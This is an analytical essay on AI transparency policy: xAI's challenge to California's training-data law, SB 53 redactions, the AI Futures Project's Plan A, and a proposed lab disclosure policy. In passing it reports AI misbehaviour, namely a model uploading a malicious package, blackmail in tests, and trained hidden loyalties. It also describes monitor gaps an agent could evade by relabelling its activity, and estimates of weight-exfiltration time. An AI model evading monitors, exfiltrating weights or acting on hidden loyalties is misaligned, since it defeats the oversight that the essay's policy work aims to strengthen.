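Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). Forcing a company to publish them, xAI said, takes its property without compensation, in violation of the US Constitution. xAI also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, and that terms such as "dataset" are too vague.

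The next day xAI posted its own short disclosure, which it said revealed no trade secrets. It told the court that full compliance would require it to disclose more.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown that any of its own were. A company that wants a court to protect a trade secret has to identify it precisely enough to distinguish it from common knowledge in the field. xAI had written mostly about AI companies in general. It admitted that many of them use overlapping datasets and argued that the differences matter, but it did not claim that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive.

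xAI may have feared that a precise description would give the secret away. But American courts can receive confidential evidence under seal, so the company could have tried to show the judge what it would not show competitors. This is the main difference between a claim of secrecy in court and a redaction under SB 53. In court, xAI had to persuade someone else that it had a secret. Under SB 53, a developer that makes the same general claim in a footnote has met its duty unless somebody challenges it.

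Bernal was more receptive to xAI's free-speech argument. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. The government has more freedom to regulate such speech, and he found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free-speech claim, because the state still had to show that the law demands no more than necessary.

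xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argued there that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect. This is plausible for an unusual source that nobody else has thought of, but weak for the public web, which every large lab already uses.

Outside groups supported the state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label and notes that the law doesn't require companies to hand over their datasets, algorithms or source code. The comparison works for protecting methods, because a cook cannot reproduce a sauce from its list of ingredients. But a food label names each ingredient, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries give only broad categories. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that the public needs such laws because the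 companies control nearly all the information about their systems.

*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI at the hearing on 18 November. They referred to recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, but one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November, so developers still have to comply.

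California's lawyers defend AB 2013 by stressing that it requires only high-level descriptions. If the court upholds the law for that reason, the state will find it harder to argue later that OpenAI's summary is too general.

### The White House's secret testing rules

The US government has also withheld information about AI. In June 2026 President Trump ordered his administration to write a framework for testing powerful AI models before release. Officials finished it by 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies, but did not publish it.

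Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticized this decision in Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. He cites a report that the public would not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators use, or which "trusted partners" get early access to models. Without these facts, he argues, people cannot tell whether a model passed or failed because of how safe it was or because of its maker's connections in government.

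Londoño accepts one reason for secrecy, which is that details of a test might help somebody carry out a cyberattack. He thinks officials could withhold those details and publish the rest, including the definition of a covered model. Such a definition has a low L in the cost-benefit test, because an attacker learns nothing from it, and a considerable B, because a small developer needs it to know whether the rules apply.

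More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework in September. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, and that the signatories think secrecy favours the biggest labs. Preventing developers from preparing for the tests is a weak reason to keep this framework secret, because the large companies whose models the government most needs to test were among those that saw it.

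The framework and the later White House accord are both voluntary, so a lab that dislikes the rules can decline to take part. But if a lab advertises that its model passed, customers cannot find out what the test involved.

### Anthropic's proposed law

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) called for a law of this kind before California passed SB 53. The law would apply only to the largest developers, for example those with annual revenue of about $100 million or annual research and capital spending of about $1 billion. They would have to publish a safety framework, certify that they follow it, and publish a system card with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would apply.

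Anthropic gives two rules for redaction. A company could remove from its framework any "sensitive information", which might include almost anything. It could remove information from a system card only if that information would endanger public safety or the safety and security of the model. The system card rule doesn't mention trade secrets. Read literally, it is stricter than SB 53, because a lab could not remove a test result merely to protect its commercial position.

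The proposal is weaker in other respects. It wouldn't require companies to explain redactions or keep the redacted text, and companies would certify their own compliance. Anthropic argued that the rules should stay flexible because evaluation methods go out of date within months. That is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but it doesn't apply to a duty to explain redactions, which would work the same way for any test.

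Anthropic had good commercial reasons to support such a law. It already published a framework and system cards, so complying would have cost it little, and the law would have prevented competitors from saving money by publishing less. Those reasons don't make the proposal a bad one, and Anthropic also pointed out that a legal duty would stop labs, presumably including Anthropic, from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures as models become more powerful.

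### What a self-applied exemption constrains

Under SB 53, a lab decides which passages of its own documents are trade secrets, but it must still publish the rest of the document, disclose that it removed something, and give a reason. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and it must carry out any test it promises in its framework. An employee or a later investigation could expose a false reason for a removal.

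The possible fine is small, though. A penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. It can be added to the lab's side of the cost-benefit test. If F is the fine and p is the chance that the lab has to pay it, a lab that considers only its own interest will disclose when

s × B + p × F > (1 − k) × L + R

Suppose a failed safety test contains nothing a competitor could use (L = 0), publishing it would cost the lab $5 million in lost sales (R = $5 million), and the lab gains nothing from the public's benefit (s = 0). A $1 million fine would not make disclosure worthwhile even if the lab were certain to pay it. With a 1 in 10 chance of detection, the expected fine is only $100,000.

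The federal draft of June 2026 would have changed both the fine and the chance of detection. It allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a lab that hid the result for 30 days could have owed $30 million. With a fine that large, the expected penalty would have exceeded the lost sales if the chance of detection was above 1 in 6. Auditors with full access would also have made detection much more likely. This calculation leaves out the bad publicity from a lawsuit, which may worry a lab more than the fine.

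A lab can also avoid the redaction rule by leaving information out of what it writes. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, and a company doesn't have to redact details it never included. If it runs ten tests and describes the three worst results as "mixed", the summary shows no redaction and the company has none to justify. The ban on misleading statements might still apply, but a company can defend a statement that it made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. Companies' summaries under AB 2013 show how much a lab can leave out this way, even where the law has no exemption for trade secrets.

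Apollo Research's contract with OpenAI provides a better check on individual redactions than SB 53 does, but SB 53 covers every large developer. The act makes it hard for a lab to publish nothing, though it does much less to stop a lab from omitting the most important facts from what it publishes.

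## The proposal to make all frontier research public

No law or contract in force in 2026 requires a lab to make its training methods public. In July of that year, the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, proposed a change in *AI 2040*. Under its Plan A, almost all research at frontier labs would become public as it happened, while model weights and a few other things would stay secret. The group recommends the plan but does not predict that anyone will adopt it.

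### An agreement between two governments

Plan A depends on an agreement between the United States and China, so it is not advice to a single lab. The agreement would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. In the group's scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing chips and gather nearly all of them in data centres that both sides could inspect. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects to find 98.5% of existing chips. Each country would regulate its own companies. The two countries would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts. If one side broke the deal, the other could destroy the violator's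 data centres but would lose its own.

The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to an interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Kokotajlo also cited a roughly 15% chance that the plan would end in total catastrophe even if governments adopted it.

Under such an agreement, each government needs to know that the other is not training a forbidden model, and the two have to decide together what to forbid. The group considered four ways of handling research to make this possible:

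| Option | Who sees the research | What leaves the research site | Share of algorithms that would leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | Nearly everything except weights and some data | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and inspectors on site | Weights, redacted reports and the researchers themselves | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and inspectors who may not leave | Weights only | About 14% |
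| A halt to large-scale research | Nobody, since there is none | Nothing new | No estimate |

Algorithmic security would be very hard on the staff. They could not go home or send messages out, because a person can memorize a method and a written report could contain hidden model weights. Governments would also have to trust inspectors whom they could barely question. The fourth option belongs to a different plan, in which governments stop frontier development.

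The group recommends the first option.

### Where the leak estimates come from

The group expects only 67% of algorithms to leak even when nearly everything is public, because it thinks some progress does not consist of ideas that anyone can pass on. A new architecture is easy to pass on, but a huge collection of training tasks is not, nor is software designed around particular chips. Some methods also work only at a scale that a secret project couldn't afford. The 67% figure is therefore mostly a guess about how much of AI progress can be passed on. The figure for filtered transparency is high because researchers would regularly leave the site, which the group expects to be the main way that methods get out.

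The group calls these numbers very rough and says its members are not security experts. It would like security experts to make their own forecasts, including how soon each leak would happen. The difference between 67% and 47% probably understates what secrecy would achieve, because a secret project gets a published method on the first day but may wait months or years for one that leaks through departing staff.

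Taken at face value, the figures support openness over half-measures. Let H be the harm if every algorithm leaked, and suppose that harm is proportional to the share that leaks. Moving from filtered to total transparency then adds 0.67H − 0.47H = 0.20H of harm, while moving from algorithmic security to total transparency adds 0.53H. A government unwilling to confine researchers has already accepted most of the harm, so the benefits of publication only have to exceed the additional 0.20H.

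### What the public would see

Plan A separates data centres that run finished models for customers from those where companies do research. At the research sites, companies would store information in three databases:

1. A closed database would hold the weights, the numbers a model computes while running, some of the training data and some of the training settings. No person inside or outside the company could view it directly.
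2. An internal database would hold everything else, including code, prompts and chains of thought. Only people on site could read it directly.
3. A public database would record everything that enters or leaves. Anyone could request an item from the internal database, and the answer would then appear here.

Members of the public could also buy computing time at the research sites and have the same access as a company's own researchers. They could experiment on half-trained versions of a model, or ask an AI to read the internal records and write a short report. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as wanting openness about "everything but the model weights". This slightly overstates the plan, since some data and settings would stay closed too.

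These rules would have settled most of the arguments about Astra. Anyone could have checked the code to see whether the model loops its layers, and then tested how much the looping interferes with oversight.

To protect the weights, the plan caps all outgoing traffic at about one megabyte per second. Users would bid for this capacity, and a copy of everything sent out would go to a free public archive. At this speed, the two-terabyte model from the earlier example would take about 23 days to send, while a 10-kilobyte description of an algorithm would take a hundredth of a second. The cap would slow theft of the weights but would not protect algorithms, as the group intends.

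Twenty-three days is a short time to steal something as valuable as a frontier model. A thief could also compress the weights to half a byte each, as many users of open models already do, and finish in under six days. Both figures assume that the thief uses all the capacity and doesn't hide the weights. Alexander's claim that a theft over the network would take decades would be about right if the thief had to hide the weights in 0.3% of the traffic, since 23 days divided by 0.003 is about 21 years. The protection therefore depends as much on the public archive as on the speed limit. The companies would also need to guard the much faster connection that carries finished weights to the data centres serving customers.

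### Scrutiny of safety cases

The group's chief argument for openness is that governments would make better decisions. For instance, officials would have to judge whether a new architecture is too hard to oversee. If the research were secret, the only experts who had seen the latest evidence would work for the company that wanted to use the design. Officials could show the evidence to rival companies, which would gladly point out a competitor's recklessness, but they share its interest in light regulation. If the research were published, anyone could write a risk analysis.

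Cotra, who had to justify each of METR's questions to the labs in advance, adds that making research public could also allow simpler rules. Several labs have said they do not intend to put too much training pressure on their models' chains of thought. "Too much" is hard to define in a contract, but if the training records were public, competitors' researchers could see what a lab was doing and object at once. Cotra thinks these researchers have perhaps the most relevant expertise and the best incentives.

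Outsiders who notice a danger still need a way to stop it. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which lets a model keep learning after its release, so that earlier tests no longer describe it. Outsiders notice, and American regulators object. The American president and Xi Jinping threaten and yell at each other before agreeing on a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique by a blogger who welcomes public knowledge of how labs train their models, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such a dispute short of destroying data centres. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to propose and would accept a better idea.

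A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined a similar episode going badly. An Indian company publishes a paper that is too vague for others to reconstruct its technique. Academics suspect that the technique makes models smarter than it appears to, and they write to the American regulator, which has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time officials reach their Indian counterparts, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. The underlying problem is real, because publication spreads a dangerous method as fast as it spreads the warning. It therefore reduces danger only if somebody can act on the warning quickly.

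### The reason to race

Companies spend heavily on finding new methods because keeping them secret gives them a lead. Suppose a method costs $50 million to find and lets its inventor take $200 million of business from competitors before they catch up. If competitors can read about the method on the first day, most of the $200 million disappears and the search may no longer be worth the cost.

The group applies this to neuralese, the unwritten reasoning that people feared in Astra. Many researchers would be sorry to lose readable chains of thought, but each company has a reason to explore designs that weaken them, in case a competitor does so first. If all research were public, a company could see that nobody else was exploring such designs and would gain little by doing so itself. Under filtered transparency, companies would again be tempted to explore them, and a company that had found one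 would have a reason to persuade inspectors that it was less dangerous than it sounded.

The argument applies better to inventing a method than to using one. Looping was already public before the news about Astra, and it was still attractive because it promised to save money. When a public method makes models cheaper, a company that refuses it falls behind those that use it. Openness doesn't remove this pressure but a ban would, so the agreement matters more than the publication in a case like Astra's.

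Readers also worried that the company that invents a method would still have a head start, because it could have a product ready while competitors were reading the code. Another worry was that companies might move their money into research that is useless to anyone without particular data or hardware. Plan A keeps some datasets closed, so some of the competition over secret algorithms could shift to secret data.

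The reader who predicted this shift also pointed out that people tend to underinvest in things that everybody can use for free. The AI Futures Project replied that underinvestment in algorithmic research was "a feature, not a bug". It wants most progress to come from more chips, which inspectors can count and governments can destroy if the deal fails.

### Hidden loyalties

A company could secretly train a model to favour its chief executive or a political party. Cotra considers this especially worrying because governments and militaries may come to depend on such models. Under Plan A, American and Chinese monitors would track every step of training and publish the record, so a company that lied about a model's values would leave evidence. The two governments could hide a model's loyalty only by colluding. Under filtered transparency, inspectors might be too busy to notice a political bias,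 or might have the same bias themselves.

The group believes that total transparency basically ends this threat. That seems too strong, because training data is an obvious place to hide a loyalty and some of the data would be in the closed database. A company could publish code with nothing suspicious in it and train the model on examples that no person can read. Outsiders could test the finished model, but they might never test the rare situation in which the loyalty appears. How much protection the public gets therefore depends heavily on which datasets stay closed.

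### Covert projects

The main drawback the group admits is that published methods would help anyone secretly building AI outside the agreement. It accepts this because such a project would have few chips. Its scenario for a covert Chinese project assumes about 500,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. The world would have about 200 million such chips at the start of 2029 and use roughly half of them for AI research, so the open projects would have about 200 times as much computing power for research. Alexander reports the group's estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

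All of this assumes that powerful AI will keep needing enormous numbers of chips, which several readers doubted. If somebody published a far more efficient way to train models, small groups could use it on ordinary hardware, and inspectors would struggle to find them. New methods might also improve open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Nobody can take back a published method, so governments would find openness harder to reverse than secrecy.

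One reader proposed restricting the ideas themselves. Only people with security clearances would learn about advanced AI, American and Chinese officials would sit in each other's labs, and spreading what they learned would be a serious crime. Another reader replied that both governments would then have any dangerous method and either could run it in secret, so the agreement might collapse anyway. The AI Futures Project saw some benefit in restrictions but thought they would make the public worse at judging AI's risks.

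The group recommends openness because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. Someone who expects a cheap and dangerous algorithm within a few years should probably reject that recommendation, whatever the true leak percentages are.

### Tests that nobody wants to run

The group also concedes that total transparency could encourage "safety theater". A company that tests its own model for misbehaviour could not keep a bad result private, so it might run only the tests it expected the model to pass. Anthropic received hostile coverage for reporting Claude's blackmail, which gives companies some reason to behave this way. Filtered transparency is better on this point, because only inspectors and some other companies would learn of the result.

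Plan A would partly remedy this drawback by letting outsiders buy computing time and run the missing test themselves. Laws that require companies to publish their results, but don't give outsiders access to the models before release, have the same drawback without that remedy.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also argues that the equipment that lets governments monitor AI chips would make it technically easy for them to read most of what people ask AI systems. The plan lets some services keep no record of customers' questions, but only with weaker models and a small share of the world's computing power. The author who replied said that the plan would still work if these services had a much larger share.

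### Who would agree to it

The group acknowledges that leading companies would probably oppose the plan, because secret algorithms are some companies' main advantage over competitors. It also expects resistance from much of the US executive branch. xAI went to court over having to publish a summary of its training data, so a law forcing companies to publish their whole training recipe would certainly face a constitutional challenge.

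China might also refuse. The blogger who wrote the critique puts the American lead in model quality at perhaps eight months, and points out that China leads in making batteries, power plants and industrial robots. China's leaders may not believe they need one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid falling behind. The plan's defenders replied that if China catches up, the United States will have more reason to want a deal.

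Cotra would like to see total research transparency but calls it "a very tall order". The US government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the country would lose much of its lead over China. Another large part of that lead is computing power, which Cotra notes Plan A would probably shrink as well. She expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors, and is especially hopeful about embedding them in the labs. But she warns that anything short of total transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust the most powerful AI systems.

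Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that will probably not listen.

### One lab alone

If OpenAI alone published its code, experiments and training records on the terms of Plan A, outsiders could check its safety claims in detail and run tests that it had avoided. For OpenAI's models, this benefit would be almost as great as under the agreement. The protection against hidden loyalties would be weaker, because no government monitors would confirm that the published records were complete.

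The proposal would have the opposite effect on the race from the one the group wants. Competitors would get OpenAI's methods free and could still profit by hiding their own. They could use those methods to train more powerful models without any ceiling, and no agreement would limit the chips available to a secret project. In the cost-benefit test, L would be far larger than under Plan A. OpenAI might also lose so much business that it lost its lead, and the public would then know everything about a model that was no longer very important. The Allen Institute for AI already develops fully open models, but they don't show how the leading labs train theirs.

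A law covering every American lab would avoid some of these problems. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. According to Rodriguez and Cox, his reason is that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with publishing everything, which would let Chinese labs build on American research even more easily. The first steps Kokotajlo recommends, such as limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on research and protecting whistleblowers, don't require labs to publish their methods.

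A lab could adopt much of filtered transparency by itself. Embedded evaluators already work inside labs and publish redacted reports, although the lab decides on the redactions and no foreign government sends inspectors. If the AI Futures Project is right that methods leak mainly through people who leave the building, half a dozen evaluators bound by confidentiality rules would probably add little to the risk a lab already runs with thousands of employees.

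## What a workable disclosure policy would contain

A single lab could adopt most of a good disclosure policy now, without a treaty or a new law. The policy would have to specify what the lab publishes by default, who receives more than the public does and when, how the lab may redact documents, and who resolves disagreements. Researchers and nonprofits proposed answers to many of these questions in 2025 and 2026. The other answers below are inferences from the cases of Astra, Google's training accident and METR's reviews.

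### What to publish by default

Partnership on AI's draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (July 2026) applies the materiality test from financial reporting to AI disclosures. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers. Investors need to know about risks to the company's finances, while charities and governments need to know how the company affects people. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, wants companies to leave out immaterial information because a long report can make the important facts hard to find.

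The draft suggests that companies explain who on the board oversees AI, how they find and rank their risks as a whole company, and what would lead them to tell the public about a problem. It applies to a bank that uses AI as much as to a frontier lab, and it barely covers training methods. The materiality test still works for models, since a safety-relevant fact is material to anyone judging a model's risk. But materiality measures only the benefit of disclosure. A full training recipe may be material to a safety researcher and still do too much harm if published, so a lab also needs the cost-benefit test.

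Under the policy, a lab would publish the following unless it had a specific reason not to:

- what its models can do, including models that only its own staff use
- the results of its safety tests, with the scores a model needed to pass
- incidents in which a model caused harm or got around its controls
- known training errors that may have changed a model's behaviour
- bounds on design features that make a model harder to oversee, such as its serial depth

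Others have proposed much of this list. In January 2025 METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that labs need not share everything about their models, but should disclose dangerous capabilities and explain how they decide whether to go further. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drew up a detailed list for models in internal use. They would start with four items that cost a lab little:

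- which kinds of bad behaviour it watches for and how it would respond
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones
- what safeguards it applies to the internal models
- how many of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews

The duty to publish training errors and design bounds is an inference from the cases. Anthropic's disclosures show that a lab can describe an error usefully without revealing a method. The company reported that a technical fault had exposed about 8% of its Mythos model's chains of thought to the reward function, the part of training that scores the model's work. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that the fault also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. In August Anthropic put the exposure for two newer models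 at no less than 2.7% of training episodes, and Webull reports that new controls are meant to cut it below 0.1%. Although competitors cannot train a model with these figures, researchers can use them to decide how far to trust each model's written reasoning and to check later whether the company met its target.

A workable policy also needs a closed list of reasons for withholding information. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI promises to publish test results for major releases but allows redaction "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". The words "such as" leave the list open to other reasons. A stricter policy would permit redaction only for trade secrets, security, privacy and legal duties, and would explicitly exclude embarrassment as a reason.

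A disclosure list cannot include a danger that nobody has thought of. In March, a METR employee testing Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company found that it covered only activity that Anthropic's software had labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. An agent could have avoided the monitors altogether by changing a single setting to relabel its activity. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) quotes METR's remark that some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An outsider writing a questionnaire would be unlikely to ask about that setting.

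A lab therefore needs evaluators who can investigate on their own initiative. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that the lab grant evaluators' requests for information by default and give a specific reason for any refusal. In the spring, METR instead had to justify each question to four companies. The lab's own staff will often notice a new danger first, so any employee should be able to propose an item for disclosure, whether or not it is on the list.

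### Who receives what

*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that companies should start with the people who will read a report and the decisions those people have to make. A benchmark score may help an AI researcher or a customer but mean very little to an investor. Partnership on AI has sorted eight kinds of report by audience. It considers system cards a primary source for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers, but only relevant for investors and civil society. It gives incident reports the same four main audiences, but expects investors and civil society to make little use of them. This seems to underestimate how much civil society would use them, since people with no commercial interest in OpenAI debated the attack on Hugging Face in detail.

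A frontier lab has to sort individual facts as well as reports, because one document may contain both a harmless test score and a trade secret. In the table below, vetted researchers are people the lab has screened for structured access, and evaluators work under a confidentiality agreement.

| Item | Public | Vetted researchers | Evaluators | Government | When the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
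| Abilities of a released model | Test results | Access to run their own tests | Internal results too | Internal results too | At release |
| Abilities of a model in internal use | General comparison with released models | Nothing more | Full results and use of the model | Full results | Soon after staff start using it |
| Safety tests, including failures | Results and pass marks | Methods and sample transcripts | Everything | Results and methods | At release, then every 90 days |
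| Incidents | What happened and what the lab changed | Transcripts without victims' details | Full logs | Full report | Once the lab has warned those affected |
| Training errors | Cause, share of training affected, effect on the model | Kinds of task affected | Training records | Training records on request | In the next regular report |
| Design features that weaken oversight | A bound | Tests of the feature's effect | The design | The design on request | At release or when the bound changes |
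| Unrepaired weakness in a safeguard | Nothing yet | Details, if they can help to repair it | Full details | Full details if serious | After the repair or on a fixed date |
| Architecture and training recipe | General description | Nothing more | What they need, on site | On request, with secure storage | When rivals probably know |

Nobody outside the lab receives the model weights. Evaluators run the model on the lab's own computers.

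Charnock, Moreno and colleagues propose the same basic division, with a general summary for the public and the sensitive details for regulators and trusted outsiders. Sharing details this way has worked for safeguards. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the filters that screen for misuse. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used the results to strengthen them.

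The summary is the weak point of this division because a lab can make it too general to be useful, as some companies did with their training data summaries in California. The policy therefore calls for a figure, pass mark or bound in the public column wherever one exists.

For incidents, the lab can often publish the evidence itself. Anthropic released the transcript of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software. The model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model still took offensive actions. Other researchers can use the original transcript to check Anthropic's judgement that the model was misaligned and not just confused.

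### When to publish

A system card published at release can come weeks after a model becomes available inside the lab. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Reports on a fixed schedule could easily miss such a period. If a lab reports every 90 days, the chance that a report falls within a given six weeks is about 47% (42 in 90). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* provides for risk reports every three to six months, and at six months the chance drops to about 23%.

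Charnock, Moreno and colleagues would have labs report every 90 days or whenever their internal use of AI changes significantly, whichever comes sooner. To define a significant change, they cite a proposal by Delaney and colleagues that a lab should report again when something undermines its published safety case. The length of the report would depend on how much the risk had grown, so a quarter with no new model might need only a page. The table uses a simpler trigger, under which a lab would report when its staff start using a model clearly more capable than any it has described in public.

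Any disclosure trigger relies on the lab to notice and admit that something has changed. Evaluators who work on site all year could catch a missed trigger. News of a powerful internal model may also encourage competitors to speed up, so the public would at first get only a general comparison, while evaluators and the government would get the scores.

A lab should delay disclosing some items. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues suggest that a lab could tell auditors and regulators immediately how an internal model is related to its public ones, and tell everyone else after a short delay. An unrepaired weakness has to stay secret for longer. But a delay without an end date can turn into permanent secrecy. The four companies that learned together of their models' break-ins took up to seven weeks to tell the public. The lab should set an end date when the delay begins and explain any extension publicly.

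### How redactions would work

METR and Anthropic have already tried most of a good redaction procedure. In March 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging its work, with five passages removed and a footnote giving the reason for each. METR had read the full text. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the scope of the redactions and assesses whether the stated reasons were right, whether Anthropic weighed them reasonably against the public's interest, and whether any of the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

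Anthropic gave intellectual property as the reason for four of the redactions. METR found that one of these passages contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It also thought that a passage removed for "public safety reasons" concerned the company's operational security too. These corrections are minor, but they show that a reviewer can check a stated reason and report the result without revealing the text. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic to some degree without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm.

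Anthropic used a similar procedure for its report on Mythos Preview. It gave two grounds for redacting a passage: that it would increase the risk of misuse, or that it would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Anthropic asked all internal and external reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

Under the policy, the lab would record every redaction in a public log. An entry might read as follows (the details are invented):

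- **Passage:** about 60 words on the monitoring of internal agents
- **Reason:** security weakness, not yet repaired
- **Effect on the reader:** the missing text makes the monitoring look weaker
- **Evaluator's view:** agrees with the reason; the passage is important to the conclusion
- **Next review:** 1 March 2027

The third line is an inference from METR's October review of Anthropic, in which the non-public examples were less favourable than the rest. Charnock, Williams and colleagues proposed the evaluator's statement. They would also give the lab a limited time to request redactions, forbid it from removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and leave editorial control with the evaluator.

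A log of redactions does not cover information the lab never put in its report. In private correspondence, Anthropic told METR that an automated check for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. It also told METR about flaws in a test of how well the model could carry out suspicious work unnoticed. Neither fact was in Anthropic's report, and the public learned of them from METR's review. METR did not examine whether Anthropic should have included such information. An evaluator's statement should therefore cover omissions as well as redactions. The lab could also publish a list of its planned tests before running them, so that readers would notice a missing result.

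Companies should not be able to withdraw from a review without the public knowing, either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that each of the four participating companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. Charnock, Williams and colleagues discuss a compromise in which a company may block the findings but must tell the public that the review took place, when, and for what purpose. They prefer a guarantee that the company cannot block the findings at all. The compromise would be a clear improvement on silent withdrawal, and might be acceptable for a lab's first project with an unfamiliar evaluator.

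The policy should also include a log of its own revisions. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, found that outsiders have difficulty tracing the revisions and that the gaps in the record are not random. A lab could fix this with little effort by keeping all old versions online and listing each change with its reason.

### Harmless facts that add up

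Details that are harmless separately may reveal a method when combined. Suppose a lab publishes that each token passes through 240 layers of its model. It has already told a cloud provider, in a public document, that the model's layers take up 1,200 gigabytes, and one of its engineers has mentioned at a conference that each layer takes up 20 gigabytes. A competitor can divide 1,200 by 20 to find that the model has 60 distinct layers. If all of them loop equally often, each token must pass through them four times to reach 240.

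Intelligence agencies have long used this argument to keep apparently trivial facts secret. The argument is sound but has no natural limit, because almost any fact about a model is a clue to something. In the online discussion *Asks for Anthropic*, the Anthropic employee Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares keeping confidentiality while talking about AI risk in public to holding a long conversation on the subject without revealing anything learned from, or "even just informative about", the website on which he was writing. That rule is sensible for an employee who speaks without a colleague to check him, but a company that applied it to its official reports could withhold nearly everything.

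One staff member should keep a list of what the lab has already published and check each new item against it. If the combination seems dangerous, the lab would have to show an evaluator, in private, which secret the new item would reveal and which published facts would help reveal it. If nobody can do this, the objection to publishing is probably weak.

Even a valid objection rarely requires the lab to withhold the item. In the example, the lab could have stated that the depth was at most 240 layers. The competitor would still know the model had 60 distinct layers, but could not tell whether it ran through them once, twice or four times. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues likewise suggest that labs publish normalised or general figures for the computing power they devote to internal models, since exact figures might reveal their research strategy.

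Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that data about a model's training tasks is sensitive mainly when a lab shares it in bulk. An evaluator could therefore inspect a few hundred tasks for anything that rewards bad behaviour without obtaining a useful training set. The evaluator should choose the tasks at random, because the transcripts OpenAI selected after the Hugging Face attack contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

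### Three items under the cost-benefit test

The cost-benefit test favours disclosure when

B > (1 − k) × L

where B is the benefit to those who would use the information, k is the chance that rivals know it already or soon will, and L is the loss if they learn it from the lab. The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars, and apply the test to a model like Astra. In one column rivals probably don't know the item (k = 0.2), and in the other they probably do (k = 0.9).

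| Item | B | L | Expected loss at k = 0.2 | Expected loss at k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full architecture | 60 | 500 | 400: withhold | 50: publish |
| Bound on serial depth | 40 | 10 | 8: publish | 1: publish |
| Account of a training error | 15 | 1 | 0.8: publish | 0.1: publish |

The answers for the depth bound and the training error don't depend on what rivals know, and even large mistakes in the estimates wouldn't change them. At k = 0.2, L would have to be more than five times as high for the bound, and nearly 19 times as high for the training error, before secrecy became the better choice.

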